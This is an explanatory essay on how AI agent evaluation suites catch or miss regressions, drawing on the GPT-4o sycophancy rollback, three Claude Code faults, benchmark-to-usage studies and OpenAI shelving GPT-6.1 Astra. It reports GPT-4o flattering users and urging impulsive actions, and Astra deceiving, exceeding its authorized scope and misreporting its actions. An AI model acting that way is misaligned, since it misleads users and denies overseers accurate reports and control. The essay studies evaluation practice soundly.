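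Deleting half the tests would raise the share of clean runs to only 37%, while making each test stable enough to pass 99.9% of the time would raise it to 82%. Rerunning each failed test once, as with the regression tasks, would cut false alarms to about 2% of harmless changes. But a change that made the agent fail one test half the time would go undetected three times out of four. Real failures also tend to cluster, because one slow server can affect many tests. More than 13% of runs would then be clean, but the bad runs would contain more failures.

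### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the flagship model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks that came before the release. The *offline* evaluations, which involve no users, covered subjects such as mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, with mostly good results. An *A/B test*, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with those of users on the old one, also went well. Lambert's *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025) estimates that such a process produces hundreds of signals. But no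 evaluation in the release process tracked sycophancy, even though OpenAI's researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

Some of the experts who tried the model by hand reported that it felt slightly off. OpenAI chose the good numbers over their unease and released the update. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, calls this decision the biggest miss. Lambert attributes it to researchers' and engineers' habit of trusting what they can measure over a gut feeling.

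A larger A/B test probably wouldn't have helped. OpenAI's A/B tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update's training had used the same kind of ratings as a reward. The test therefore partly measured what training had directly rewarded. OpenAI also acknowledges that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

More tests of mathematics wouldn't have helped either, but a few conversations in which a user proposes a bad idea might have exposed the problem. OpenAI explained that its offline evaluations weren't "broad or deep enough". That is a reason to cover more behaviours, which a team can do without a much larger suite.

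The update also combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. A team that tests changes one at a time should also test them together before release.

A sycophancy evaluation would have made a difference only if a bad result could stop the release. At the time, OpenAI used its evaluations of hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block launches. Afterwards it said it would treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even if A/B tests look good and the only evidence against the model is qualitative.

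### Three faults in Claude Code

In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes. Each affected different users at different times, so they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. At first, neither employees' own use nor the company's evaluations reproduced the problems.

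The first change was a deliberate trade-off. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium because long pauses could make the program appear frozen. Its evaluations had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks. Users preferred the better results, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that internal evaluations failed to catch any of the three faults, but in this case they had measured a loss. Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind the loss, and a larger suite would not have corrected that misjudgment.

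The second was a bug in how Claude Code handled the model's earlier reasoning, which it normally keeps so that the model can see why it made each edit. From March 26, the program was supposed to clear old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, it cleared the reasoning again on every later turn, and the agent became forgetful and repetitive. Code reviews, several kinds of automated tests and employees' daily use all failed to catch the bug. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed it on April 10.

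A suite whose tasks all start in new sessions can't reveal this bug, whether it has 50 tasks or 5,000. A single test that simulates an hour's pause and then continues for several turns could have caught it. Employees were less likely to notice the bug because many used a different version of the program than the public did. An unrelated change to the display also hid it in most command-line sessions.

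The third change was a line in the system prompt meant to make Claude Opus 4.7 less wordy. It told the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, at most 100 in its final response. Anthropic released it on April 16, after several weeks of testing had shown no regressions. While investigating the complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line on April 20.

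This fault is good evidence for a broad evaluation suite. A targeted evaluation of concision would have scored the new line as an improvement, since the line did what its writers wanted. But the line also made the agent's code worse, which only an evaluation of something apparently unrelated to concision could reveal.

A drop in one evaluation out of many can also be luck. If each of 40 evaluations had a 2.5% chance of showing a significant drop when nothing had changed, at least one would show a drop 64% of the time. But if the two models' results are independent, the chance that at least one evaluation would show a drop for both is only about 2.5%. The agreement between the models therefore makes luck less likely, though Anthropic reports neither the number of evaluations nor a margin of error.

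Anthropic decided to run a broad suite of evaluations on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep testing the effect of each line of the prompt. Any change that could make the agent less capable will also go through a broader suite, a gradual rollout and a *soak period*, in which the new version runs for a while before the company relies on it. More employees will use the public version.

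Traces from real use were another way to notice the decline. InfoQ describes Stella Laurenzo's independent audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files, which found that the agent had shifted from studying the code first to editing it first. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all of her findings. Still, a team could easily track how much its agent reads before its first edit, without writing new tasks.

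### The case for a large suite

The best argument for a large suite is that nobody knows in advance what a change will break. Suppose a new prompt harms 3 of an agent's 100 behaviours. A suite covering 10 behaviours chosen at random has a 27% chance of including at least one of the three, while a suite covering 60 has a 94% chance. The gain comes entirely from covering more behaviours, because 1,000 tests of the same 10 would still have a 27% chance.

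Showing that a failure is rare takes many trials of the same behaviour. If an agent completes $n$ independent trials without failing, its true failure rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. Showing that an agent deletes files without permission less than once in 1,000 risky situations therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. Even a narrowly targeted evaluation may have to be large when the failure is severe.

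Small effects also take many trials to detect. Reliably detecting a fall from 70% to 67% takes about 3,750 independent trials per version. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) calculates the uncertainty for SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks. Claude Fable 5 beat Opus 4.8 by 10.8 points, but the true lead could be anywhere from 6.4 to 15.2. With that much uncertainty, a 3-point drop would be too small to distinguish from noise.

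It also makes sense for regression suites to grow, because any fault a team has fixed could return, and writing a test for it usually takes less work than finding it again. Automatic checks matter most when versions change quickly. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, can train and release a new version of its Composer model in about five hours. It runs its evaluation suites on each version before release, several times a day if necessary, which would be too often for people to review each version thoroughly.

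LangChain could accept all of these arguments, since it objects to tests added without a reason. The disagreement is mostly about what happens when a team keeps adding tests by default. The team will sometimes cover a behaviour it would never have thought to target, but it will also pay to run many tests that don't affect any decision.

### Whether test scores predict real use

Testing every change on users would avoid the question of suite size, but Jha and colleagues point out that A/B tests take weeks, use a lot of engineering time and may give some users a worse product. A *shadow deployment* runs the new agent on real requests without showing anyone its output. This avoids the harm to users, but the team can't see how they would have reacted. Offline suites are faster and easier to repeat, but they help a team decide whether to adopt a change only if their scores are related to how the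 agent performs in use.

*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (Gong, Liggett and colleagues, 2026) compares scores on five offline benchmarks with the results of 20 complete A/B tests, which Copilot's developers ran in two phases. The product tested is simpler than a full agent. A model predicts a programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts, dismisses or ignores it. The table shows some of the rank correlations. A correlation of 1 means that two measures put the versions in the same order, and −1 means the opposite order. "Code kept" is the number of characters that users accepted and hadn't undone five minutes later.

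| Offline measure | Measure in real use | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total score on recorded editing situations | Suggestions accepted | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Total score on recorded editing situations | Suggestions dismissed | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Multi-line code completion | Code kept | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Number of times the model made no suggestion | Code kept | 0.28 | −0.19 |
| Judge's ratio of acceptances to rejections | Suggestions dismissed | −0.71 | −0.45 |
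| 19 targeted cases | Code kept | Too few data | 0.06 |

The researchers found no statistically significant correlation after correcting for the number of pairs they tested. The second row is the most worrying, because versions with better scores tended to annoy users more. This may be because the benchmark rewards a model for making more suggestions, whether or not users want them. The judge's ratio looks more promising. For that measure, a model judge assesses each new suggestion given how a user responded to an earlier one in the same situation.

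These results are too uncertain to show that the benchmarks are useless. Each correlation was calculated from only 8 to 10 versions, so even a value of 0.6 could be due to chance. The researchers had also used offline scores to choose which versions to try on users, which narrows the range of scores and can hide a real relationship.

The team took the 19 targeted cases from failures its members noticed while using the product. One was a tendency to write the right code a line or more away from where it belonged, which neither the other offline benchmarks nor the A/B tests had revealed. The team used the 19 cases to screen models saved every 100 training steps, and put only the promising models through the four larger benchmarks, then use by staff, and finally A/B tests.

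Scores on the 19 cases barely correlated with how much code users kept, but the team found them useful for rejecting versions with known faults. A targeted test can therefore be worth running even if it doesn't predict general satisfaction. Of the 24 versions that passed the offline stages and reached an A/B test, including four that the team stopped early, only two were finally chosen for release.

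Some of what users notice doesn't depend on the model. An editor change stopped ignored suggestions from reappearing and cut dismissals by 22%, with the same model. A suite that tests only the model's output would miss this improvement.

Agreement between offline and online results can also depend on which score a team compares. *CodeReviewBench* (2026) ranks tools that review proposed code changes. Offline, every tool reviews the same 50 changes, and experts have decided which comments are correct. Online, the benchmark draws on more than 500,000 changes and records whether developers acted on each tool's comments. The two rankings agreed fairly well on precision (correlation 0.69) but not on F1, which also counts missed problems (correlation −0.05). Both figures are rough, because the reported significance level implies only about 11 tools.

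*From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026), a paper on conversational AI, recommends measuring the link between offline scores and user behaviour instead of assuming it. In its method, a team commits to an offline prediction before any user in the experiment sees the new version, then stores that prediction with the A/B test result. A team that does this for every release will gradually learn how far it can trust its suite, and for which kinds of change.

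Tasks from real use may help a suite's scores reflect how well an agent works in practice. Jain, in *How we compare model quality in Cursor*, reports that rankings on CursorBench, which the company builds from its own engineers' sessions, match its online measures better than public benchmarks do. Cursor chose both the tasks and the online measures, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence. Jain also reports that live experiments catch regressions the suite misses, such as output that satisfies a grader but is worse to work with. Heule and Katz, in *Continually improving our agent harness*, describe using both CursorBench and live experiments to judge changes to Cursor's harness.

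### Higher scores and finished work

Hua tested whether models with higher public benchmark scores help programmers finish more work. On June 12, 2026, a US export control directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days, and most of its users moved to Opus 4.8. Hua followed 297 of them on GitHub and compared them with 8,908 developers who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. Hua measured the share of their *pull requests*, or proposed code changes, that were merged within seven days.

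Access to Fable 5 raised this share by 1.4 points, with an interval from −1.4 to +4.3. Among 1,208 developers who switched to newer models in five other upgrades, Hua found a change of −0.9 points, with an interval from −1.9 to +0.2. The newer models in the study had gained 5 to 18 points on SWE-Bench Pro, but there was no clear gain in accepted work.

The measure had little room to improve, however, because almost 95% of pull requests were already being merged before the upgrades. In a sample of 2,019, programmers had merged their own changes in 95% of cases, usually without anyone else's approval. A merge therefore mostly shows that programmers considered their own work finished. The number of merged changes per week has no such ceiling. It rose by an estimated 2.4%, but the interval runs from −4.9% to +10.2%, so the study can't rule out a 10% increase in output, which would matter a great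 deal to most companies.

Hua suggests that programmers mostly delegate tasks the older models could already do. If so, a benchmark of hard problems could correctly identify the stronger model and still be a poor guide for these programmers. A team would then do better to test the work its own users delegate, including work they would delegate if they trusted the agent more.

METR (2026) had four maintainers of three open-source projects review 296 patches that agents had written for tasks in SWE-bench Verified, along with human patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They would have rejected roughly half of the agent patches that passed the automated tests, but they also accepted only 68% of the human patches. After METR adjusted for this strictness, the approval rate for agent patches was still 24 percentage points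 below the test score on average.

The maintainers rejected patches for poor code quality, for breaking other code and sometimes for not solving the problem. More tests of the same function wouldn't detect poor style, but an evaluation of code quality might. The gap may overstate the agents' shortcomings, because the agents had only one attempt and, unlike human programmers, couldn't respond to reviews. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may do better.

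A constant gap between test scores and maintainers' approval would be harmless to a team comparing versions, since it would lower every version's score equally. METR found that approval rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, which would mean that the tests exaggerate progress. That result is only weakly significant, and it shrinks to 4.1 points, with a very wide margin of error, when METR includes only the leading model at each date. But the gap did vary between models. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models, so a suite that checks only whether code works could rank models in the wrong order.

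### Teams that have no suite

Many companies run agents without a suite of test tasks. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of people responsible for 86 agents in production or pilot use. Fifteen of the teams interviewed had no curated set of tasks with expected results and relied instead on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring. Among the 31 survey respondents who described their evaluation methods, 74% used human review, 52% a model judge and 42% rule-based checks.

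Interviewees gave several reasons for this. Regulated fields have little public data, and collecting and labelling examples can take months. An agent customized for each client may need different tests for each one. Sometimes teams learn the correct result only much later, as when an LLM agent's mistake on an insurance task leads to a financial loss or delays a patient's approval. The five teams that did have test sets built their own, mostly from existing material such as logs and support tickets.

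The study doesn't show that agents can do without evaluation suites. Most of these agents worked under close supervision, and 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened. A person who checks every result does much of what a grader would do. The study also includes only agents that reached users, so it can't show how many projects failed for lack of proper testing. Seven of the interviewed teams described gaps in their evaluations as a reliability problem and used expert review while they built test sets.

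Pan and colleagues drew their sample partly from their own professional networks and collected the data between April and November 2025. They advise against treating the percentages as fixed estimates. Human review also becomes harder as agents take more steps between check-ins, so teams that managed without an evaluation suite in 2025 may find that harder to do now.

### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

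In September 2026, evaluations of specific behaviours stopped a major release. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October and had described it as state of the art in areas including computer use, software engineering and science, but on September 28 it confirmed that it would not release the model. In *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, Ray (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the original request without checking back for directions.

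*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) gives the comparison behind the decision. The new model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within a task's authorized scope and one of how it reported its actions. An average over its capabilities would probably have supported release, so this is a clear example of separate behavioural results changing a decision.

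The OpenAI case is weaker evidence for keeping a suite small. OpenAI couldn't have known beforehand which of its evaluations would matter for this model, and the two that did may have been part of a much larger set. No one can compare the outcome with what would have happened if the model had been released, either.

The main difference from GPT-4o is how much weight OpenAI gave the warnings. In 2025, it had no release evaluation for the behaviour that went wrong, and it overruled uneasy testers. In 2026, it had measurements of the behaviour and acted on them. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it. OpenAI appears to have decided alone, so it could also have released the model despite the same results.
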